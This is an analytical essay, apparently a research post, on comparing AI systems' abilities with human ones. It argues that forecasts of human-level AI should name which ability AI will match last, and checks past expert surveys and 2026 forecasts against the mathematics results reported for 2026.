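Five people are far from a representative sample. A deeper problem, which zxsimon acknowledges, is that psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test results to success at work, but little such evidence for language models. The categories also come from studies of people and may not divide a machine's abilities in the same way. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical performance.

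*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, most of them from 2025, with only 36 people (12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers) on metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and awareness of the situation. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100, about the same as the engineers at 66.7 and higher than the high-school students at 62.7. The median model scored 57.9 and beat the people at only one of the 13 skills compared, judging whether it was in a test, in training or in normal use.

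Most models fell furthest behind in metacognition and self-awareness. These tests require a model to list the facts it used to solve a problem, give its confidence in an answer, or indicate whether it can solve a question it has just attempted. Using human categories caused problems here too. Li and colleagues dropped two of the self-awareness tests from the comparison because they made no sense for people. One metacognition test had models complete a questionnaire designed for people, rating statements about their own thinking from 1 to 5, but what a model reports about itself may have little to do with what it does. zxsimon suggests making models bet on their answers, so that the size of the bet shows their confidence.

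In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of much simpler skills, such as counting blocks or reading a sign. Its 544 questions come in groups of four, with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The aim is to find out whether models answer correctly every time and not just once (Rojas 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The variations also make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a question from its training data, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions.

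### Inferring abilities from existing benchmarks

New tests and large human samples are expensive. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to extract profiles from existing benchmarks. They compare the problem to judging a high jumper. We can't predict much from knowing only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because we don't know how high the bar was, but if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height.

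The researchers began with 18 abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 for a question that doesn't need the ability to 5 for one that needs a very high level of it. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, used these scales to rate about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. Their ratings for attention and for remembering to do things later differed so much that the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because many questions needed the same abilities together.

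The next step was to work backwards from each system's right and wrong answers to its level in each ability. For every ability that a question needs, the statistical model takes a margin, m, which is the system's level minus the level the question demands. It then combines the margins into a chance of success:

z = α − log(average of e^(−m))

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The constant α adjusts for how hard the questions are overall. Suppose α is 0 and a question needs two abilities. The system exceeds the demand by 3 in one and falls short by 1 in the other. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, we would average the margins and get a 73% chance of success. If only the weakest ability counted, the chance would be 27%. The formula gives 42% because it counts both abilities but gives more weight to the weaker one.

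Prunty and colleagues chose this compromise by simulating 20 systems with known profiles and checking how well the method recovered them. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that abilities combine in the same way on real tasks. They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, with these average results:

| Ability | Inferred level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
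| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (memory of events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

Object permanence, which in people means knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight, comes last on both measures. The rest of the order is less secure. The systems correctly answered 57.3% of the questions that involve planning and 59.0% of those that involve factual knowledge, so the large gap between the two inferred levels comes almost entirely from the ratings and the formula. The three weakest abilities are also the hardest for the method to separate from others. And nobody has yet checked the scales against human results,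 so a demand of 4 for one ability may not be as hard for people as a demand of 4 for another. We therefore can't conclude from the profile that AI is further behind people in planning than in language.

Language models rated the questions used to test language models, which looks circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the raters only apply scales written by human experts. That is a fair answer, although Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems tested. Leakage seems a bigger worry, and the researchers warn that a model may pass a test of understanding other minds because it has seen similar tests in training. Their questions come from existing benchmarks, including several tests of this kind, so the high level they report for social cognition may be an overestimate.

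As an alternative to equal weights, they also asked 410 workers to imagine building a robot helper for their most important activities and to divide 100 points among the abilities it would need. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and memory for procedures ranked highest for nearly every activity. Two of these are among AI's greatest strengths, but planning is one of its weaknesses. That may change, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, scored 4.25 in planning, compared with 2.37 for the next best.

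### Where the profiles agree

Factual knowledge and language were among AI's highest-scoring abilities wherever researchers measured them. AI scored lowest on long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, on reasoning about objects in Prunty and colleagues', and on metacognition and self-awareness in Li and colleagues'.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Prunty and colleagues used benchmarks made up of separate questions, which can't test whether a system retains information from one week to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues have no category for metacognition, but GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 on avoiding invented facts, which requires recognizing gaps in one's own knowledge. It also scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes and is at least close to the ability Prunty and colleagues found weakest. The two groups therefore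 partly agree on two weaknesses, reasoning about objects in space and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and only Hendrycks and colleagues tested the third, lasting memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with zxsimon about planning. They gave GPT-5 full marks, and their example task is to fit a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights. In a puzzle like this, all the conditions are known from the start, whereas the goal changes midway in zxsimon's games. "Planning" may be too broad a category for one score.

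*GIM* (2026), a benchmark covering seven categories of ability, gives a reason to doubt that the profiles are jagged at all. Models that did well overall did well in nearly all seven categories. But this result, like the correlations between benchmarks, compares models only with one another, so it wouldn't reveal a weakness they all share.

None of these scores covers physical skill. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or a robot as part of generation, but they have not yet published a result for it.

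## Why ask which ability comes last, and not only when

If human-level AI means AI that matches people at every ability on some list, it arrives when AI matches the last one. Someone who expects AI to match nine abilities by 2028 and the tenth in 2045 expects human-level AI in 2045, and faster progress on the first nine would not change that. Anyone who forecasts human-level AI in this sense is therefore forecasting when AI will match the last ability, often without saying which ability that is.

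The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose the list has ten abilities and AI has an 80% chance of matching each of them by 2035. If the ten are independent, the chance of matching all of them is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If AI will match either all of them or none, the chance is 80%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every ability and still disagree this much about human-level AI. If the abilities are independent, each would need a chance of about 93% for the chance of matching all ten to reach 50%.

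Now suppose nine of the abilities each have a 99% chance of being matched and the tenth has a 30% chance. The chance that AI matches all ten is about 27% if the abilities are independent, and it can't exceed 30% even if they aren't. Making the nine certain would add less than three points, but raising the tenth from 30% to 60% would double the total to about 55%. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the tenth ability, so a forecaster should put most of their effort into estimating it.

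This only works if the forecaster knows which ability it is. A forecaster might be sure that AI will lack exactly one of the ten abilities in 2035 but have no idea which. They would then give each ability a 90% chance of being matched by that year, even though the chance of all ten being matched is zero. We are partly in this position, because published capability profiles differ on what AI does worst.

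### What connects the dates

The dates when AI will match different human abilities are not independent. Developers use the same computers, staff and money to improve many abilities at once, and one better training method can raise most of them.

Training in one area can also improve performance in another. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss how far this transfer goes in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra thinks companies might build a flexible learner almost entirely from simulations and their own internal use, and only then apply it to the outside world. In that case, AI may match many abilities within a short period. Narayanan thinks much of the learning has to happen in real organisations doing real tasks, where data comes slowly and mistakes have serious consequences. If so, AI would need separate experience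 in each area and could match the last ability much later than the others.

Automating AI research would make the dates more strongly correlated. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a company whose AI can take over AI research will use it to build better AI, which will soon be able to do everything else. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this happening in time to affect the ten abilities. If it happens, AI has a 98% chance of matching each ability by 2035, and if it doesn't, the chance is 62%. Each ability still has an 80% chance overall, as in the first example, but the chance of all ten is now about 41%. That figure is the average of 82% if research is automated in time and less than 1% if it isn't, so the forecast depends almost completely on that one event. The correlation is probably weaker for physical skills, because even a very fast research programme has to wait for trials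 with real robots.

Governments could also delay AI's progress on every ability at once. In August 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated a 5.2% chance that the US Senate would succeed in pausing AI development before 2029 without a treaty with China, and a 19% chance with one.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI research separately from everything else. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gave new dates for two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.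 All the authors think the first will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

We can work out from these numbers how closely the authors expect other abilities to follow AI research. AI that beats experts at virtually everything would also beat them at AI research, so the second milestone can't come before the first. An author who gives the second milestone a 65% chance must therefore think that, if AI beats experts at AI research by the end of 2027, there is at least a 65% chance that it will also beat them at virtually everything else by then. An author who gives it 35%, and thinks the first milestone more likely than not, leaves at least a 15% chance that AI will beat experts at AI research by then but not at virtually everything else.

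The biggest single reason for the new dates was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

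| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

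Research taste here means judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The estimates agree fairly well, but several rely on evidence from the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Self-reports may also overstate how much AI helps.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important material, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the best evidence of which ability in AI research is likely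 to come last.

Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Zvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks these forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's benchmark trend would imply. This is consistent with METR's estimate, which was about well-specified tasks at a different company, but it suggests that AI may learn to do messy work later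 than the trend on tidy work implies. A forecaster who gives only a date can't easily express that difference.

### What an order adds to a date

A forecaster who names the last ability AI will match has to give a reason for choosing it. Three forecasters could all answer "2035" for different reasons: one thinks robots will take nine years to become good with their hands, another thinks nobody knows how to give AI a lasting memory, and the third feels that 2035 is about right. New evidence about robot hands should change the first forecast a lot and the second hardly at all, but a reader who sees only the year can't tell which forecast it is.

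Naming the abilities also makes it easier to see when two people disagree only about words. Suppose both expect AI to match every cognitive ability by 2030 and every physical one by 2045. If one counts physical skill as part of human-level AI and the other doesn't, their dates for it will be 15 years apart even though they expect the same future. Even small changes in wording can matter a lot. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for machines able to do every occupation.

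The economist Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagree about when AI will surpass humans, but by less than their forecast dates suggest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. These dates, 13 years apart, are for different milestones. When both were asked how likely AI is to be more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate and found that they agreed on a lot.

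Forecasts about order can also be easier to check along the way. Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. We will know by the end of 2027 whether he was right about each. Dates for human-level AI don't offer many such tests. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looked back at more than 400 people's forecasts for 2025. The median forecaster expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Forecasters with later dates did about as well on the 2025 questions as those with earlier ones, so the results did little to show whose dates were right.

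Checking the parts of a forecast separately can show things that an overall score hides. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* during 2026 and found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly came from things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's estimates that this speed-up, which had been the part furthest behind, was five months ahead of the scenario. Someone following only the 65% figure would not have foreseen this, and the people following the parts did not foresee it either.

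Narayanan would like to go further and test whole worldviews. He thinks precise yes-or-no questions are often too narrow, and would rather collect many indicators and judge which worldview fits them best. The order in which AI matches human abilities suits this kind of test. For example, he explains much of the difference between the tasks agents do well and badly by how serious the errors are. Mistakes are more tolerable in a research assistant's draft report than in a shopping agent's purchases. If agents became reliable at high-stakes, irreversible actions before they became good at low-stakes drafting, that would count against his explanation.

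### Objections

The last ability AI matches may not matter. If AI did everything better than people except judge cheese, it would be unreasonable to say that human-level AI had not arrived. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines "smarter-than-human AI" in a way that allows for a few tasks at which top humans still do better. I.J. Good's and Nick Bostrom's standards would need similar exceptions to be useful in practice.

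This is a good objection to treating every ability equally, but some abilities hold back many others. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people had to do the remaining tenth at their usual pace, the project would go only ten times as fast. Better AI for the first nine-tenths wouldn't speed it up any further. The last ability is worth looking for only when other work has to wait for it.

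Large effects may also come long before AI matches the last ability. In terms from logic, Cotra says Narayanan is asking about a universal statement, that AI has replaced every job, while she is asking about an existential one, where the first explosive consequences will appear. Replacing every job will take a long time because the most cautious professions will hold it up, but harmful uses won't be held up by regulators. For example, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that within a year, without any slowdown, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

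Knowing which ability comes last does not help warn of danger. An AI could hack well enough to cause a catastrophe and still be unable to make a bed. Someone worried about such dangers should ask which abilities are sufficient to cause them and when AI will have those, and should not take comfort from the abilities it still lacks. The last ability matters for other questions, such as what people will still do for a living and whether AI can run anything important without them.

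The date also depends on how many abilities are on the list, and the list has no natural end. Adding an ability can delay the date when AI matches them all, but can never bring it forward. Someone could therefore make human-level AI as unlikely as they liked by lengthening the list. For example, if abilities are independent and AI has a 99% chance of matching each by 2035, the chance of matching all of them is 90% with ten abilities, 82% with twenty and 37% with a hundred.

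Dividing an ability into several nearly identical ones doesn't have this effect in practice, because AI will match them all at nearly the same time. Adding a truly different ability does matter, which is another reason to fix the list before the results come in. Even with a fixed list, the standard may move. Narayanan points out that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that as AI takes over some of them, people's jobs shift towards what it can't yet do. Cotra adds that anyone running a company will soon be competing with people who use AI, so "human-level" at running a company will become a harder standard to meet.

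Finally, planners need dates. A government that wants to train inspectors or build power stations can do little with a forecast that memory will come last. It can use a forecast with a date, like the one Kokotajlo gave a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. As he recounts in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, he and his colleagues thought this would probably happen in 2027.

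The group had changed its dates before, in both directions. At the end of 2025 its model put superintelligence in 2034, later than before, and Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 his median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, and the group had always said it would update both ways. But a plan that depended on one of these years would have needed rewriting several times. Zvi recommends against both plans that fail if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and plans that fail if it doesn't.

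People can also act without a date. In If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. They conclude that humanity should react soon even though nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will come. Their argument supports general precautions better than it supports any particular schedule.

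Guesses about order can be just as wrong as guesses about dates. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Anyone who ordered abilities by that survey would have put great mathematics near the end. An order is useful for the reasons behind it, and these researchers' reasons, whatever they were, turned out to be bad.

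### Other things to forecast

One alternative is to keep asking for dates but define the event so precisely that nobody can dispute the result. Sentinel did this in August 2026 when it gave a 9.6% chance that a Google DeepMind model would be among the top three on Epoch's index at the end of the year. Experts have a respectable record on some questions of this type. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a set of dated AI milestones and found that experts had put six too early and six too late, usually by only a little. Todd found that more recent forecasts were nearly all too slow. He had himself forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. In both cases we can say exactly how wrong the forecasters were, but we learn little about human-level AI from questions this narrow.

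A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten thinks most of the effort spent predicting when AGI will arrive would be better spent working out what it will look like. The commenter argues that before the industrial revolution, people would have gained more from asking which industries would change first than from guessing the year. The comparison is fair, but the year would also have mattered for some decisions, such as a weaver's choice of trade for his son.

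Another option is to forecast the share of tasks or jobs that AI can do. Nils Nilsson did this when he gave Alexander Kruel dates for 80% of human jobs, and a writer quoted on Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A share has the great advantage that one ability AI is slow to match can't hold up the result. But the set of tasks or jobs being counted keeps changing. Cotra gives the example of measuring what percentage of the open problems in public software projects AI solves. Once AI can solve a certain kind of problem, people use it for all of them, so the problems left over are the ones it can't solve. A reader of Astral Codex Ten ran into the same difficulty when trying to arrange a bet on the automation of knowledge work, and wanted the terms to say whether newly created jobs would count.

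The AI Futures Project usually predicts when AI will reach a single ability with large consequences. Its Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep using even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. This definition avoids lists and percentages, and it picks an ability that could speed up the rest. But nobody will observe a company making that choice, so the group needs a measurable proxy. It first used time horizons, the length of task AI can complete, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers.

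Even a single ability of this kind has parts, and AI will match one of them last. Zvi notes that much of the discussion of the November forecasts treats research taste as the main thing holding AI research back, because people still have better ideas than AI about what to try. If that is right, the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher depends largely on when AI acquires research taste. Someone who thinks this will happen slowly has good reason to expect a date after 2027, even if AI learns to write the code quickly.

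## Which tasks experts expected AI to match last, and what happened

The largest set of forecasts about the order in which AI will match human abilities comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. Respondents expected research-level mathematics to be among the last tasks AI would match, decades after household chores, but AI matched it in 2026.

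### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. Each researcher estimated when four of them would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task could be feasible before any AI had done it.

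For each task, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time, then averaged the curves. They report the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. This method keeps extreme answers from dominating. Some respondents wrote "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. If they had averaged dates, one such answer among 250 would have added 400,000 years to the result. When probabilities are averaged instead, that answer lowers the average by at most 0.4 percentage points.

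Respondents gave most tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. In the preprint, one sentence puts the number of exceptions at four, but the list that follows has six. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave the number as six in the journal version, published under the same title in October 2025.

| Task | Expected wait from 2023 | Expected year | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
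| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 | Done |
| Routinely produce and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 years | 2045 | Proofs done, choice of theorems less clear |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 19 years | 2042 | Close, perhaps done |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 years | 2040 | No known demonstration |
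| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 12 years | 2035 | Unclear |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 years | 2035 | Unclear |

Some of the researchers also named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over completely. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard occupational categories, and computer and mathematical work came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Many respondents apparently thought the last job would be their own or one much like it. The order of the questions may have influenced them, because they had just answered one about when machines could replace AI researchers.

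### How the wording changed the answers

The survey's two dates for human-level AI, 2047 and 2116, come from two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it, and both exclude work for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, even though the two should come at nearly the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

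The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it was not peculiar to one year's sample. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. They may have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for FAOL, they also had to consider four particular jobs and name one they expected to be among the last automated.

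That final difference seems especially important here, because someone who has just spent a minute looking for the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of typical ones. If so, the HLMI respondents may have overlooked the last ability AI will match, or the FAOL respondents may have fixed on a hard case and overestimated its difficulty. The survey doesn't show which group was closer.

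A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The researchers asked half the respondents for the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the others how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent person would give the same curve either way, but the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents chose the years and 34 when they chose the probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. A third method was to ask researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years.

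Framing probably distorts the dates more than the order. Each task's date also combines answers to both kinds of question, so if one kind makes everything look further off, it should do so for laundry and theorems alike. But the survey put HLMI in 2047, three years before AI could solve a Millennium problem, and put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later still, even though machines that do every task better than people should be able to do an AI researcher's job. These are averages over people who answered different questions, so no individual need have held such a view, but the dates don't form one consistent forecast.

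### The mathematics of 2026

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that year's run of AI results began in May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled Paul Erdős's well-known conjecture about distances between points. This was the first even moderately famous open problem that a language model had resolved.

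On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution stops being smooth, in a finite time. The company also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof by an AI so far, by a significant margin.

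The survey's task was to solve one problem from a list of long-standing ones "without more input from humans". OpenAI came close to this, using agents that did the mathematics while people decided where to spend the money. On 1 September it set a new model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). When the work on Navier–Stokes looked promising, the company moved its computing power there, and the number of agents grew from about 100 to 10,000. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof after about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars.

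There is some dispute about how independently OpenAI reached the result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for nearly a year on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports his complaint that OpenAI took up the problem only after hearing rumours of their work, and then used the same unusual approach. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. If some of their ideas reached the model this way, people contributed more to the proof than it appears, though the pair had not solved the problem themselves.

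A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). This result is more famous but fits the survey's task less well, because a person helped. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

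The researchers had expected such a proof to take 27 years, and it took less than three. Their error is even larger if "feasible" is read literally, because the term allows a lab up to a year to do the task. On that reading, solving a Millennium problem was feasible by September 2025, less than two years after the survey.

AI has also done most of what the second task on the list requires. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, including a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI now routinely proves publishable theorems. But the task also requires the system to come up with the theorems, and many of the year's results answer questions that mathematicians had posed long before, so they are weaker evidence that AI can choose what is worth proving.

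Even close observers did not expect such fast progress. After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, Understanding AI reports. The leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Research papers and house wiring

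The survey's third task gives a system a one-sentence research question in machine learning. The system has to run a study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference, without further help. The Japanese company Sakana AI came fairly close in 2025. It submitted three papers written by its software to a workshop at one of these conferences, and reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch. The best models have improved greatly since then, so a well-resourced lab could probably get a system to do the whole task now. It is harder to say whether the papers would contain good ideas, and reviewers' scores are only a rough guide.

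There seems to be no public demonstration of a robot wiring a real house. An electrician has to drill through timber, pull cable through spaces that are hard to see into, and make hundreds of connections that will pass an inspection. A determined lab might get a robot to do this within a year, which would make the task feasible under the survey's definition, but robots still struggle with much easier manual work. The forecast of 2040 could be about right.

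The two tasks placed at 12 years are harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so it might be able to discover the laws of a virtual world, but those games don't require it to write differential equations.

Apart from these two, the researchers expected AI to wire a house first, then write a research paper, then prove publishable theorems, and finally solve a Millennium problem. The order so far has been nearly the reverse. AI did the mathematics first, it is at least close to writing a research paper, and wiring a house is last so far.

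### Earlier orderings

Researchers in the first AI Impacts survey made the same mistake on a larger scale. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers about 32 tasks in 2016. The researchers expected AI to take longest to prove publishable theorems (43 years), followed by winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students (34 years), and writing a best-selling novel (33 years). Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee was among the tasks they expected soonest (5.6 years), and they expected AI to assemble any LEGO set in 8.4 years.

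These figures put laundry in about 2022 and theorems in about 2059. AI now proves the theorems, while laundry at human speed is still among Ege Erdil's forecasts for 2027. By 2023, AI researchers had moved their date for theorems earlier, to 2045, which was still 19 years too late. But they had moved their forecasts later for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey that Grace and colleagues compared, so they had apparently expected too much in some areas and far too little in mathematics.

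The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne produced the best-known ranking of jobs by how likely computers were to take them over, in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With other machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations. The model used nine job characteristics related to three supposed obstacles for computers: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creativity, and social skill. It estimated the chance that each occupation could be automated within perhaps a decade or two at 4.7% for mathematicians, 4.2% for software developers and 3.8% for writers, compared with 90% for roofers and 95% for groundskeepers.

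AI can now do much of what mathematicians and developers do, but very little of what roofers do. The comparison is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne, because they scored whole occupations, and mathematicians' jobs still include teaching, choosing problems and explaining results. They also listed sensible obstacles to automation, including manual dexterity, and estimated only a 15% chance that electricians' work would be automated, which looks right so far. Their bigger mistake was to treat creativity as a single obstacle, when some kinds of original work have proved much easier for AI than others.

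Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, offered a simpler guide in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. His article included a table of tasks machine learning could do, each with an input and an output, such as producing a transcript from an audio clip or predicting from a loan application whether the customer would repay. Ng's rule of thumb was that AI could automate, then or soon, almost any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. This was good advice for a company deciding what to try in 2016, but it failed in both directions as a guide to what would come later. A Millennium problem takes people decades of thought, while the question about walking or driving to the repair shop, which several leading chatbots got wrong, takes a moment.

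### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to improve on occasional surveys by asking the same people precise questions every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir. The 2040 forecasts varied widely, with 81% in the top quartile of experts and 30% in the bottom quartile (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

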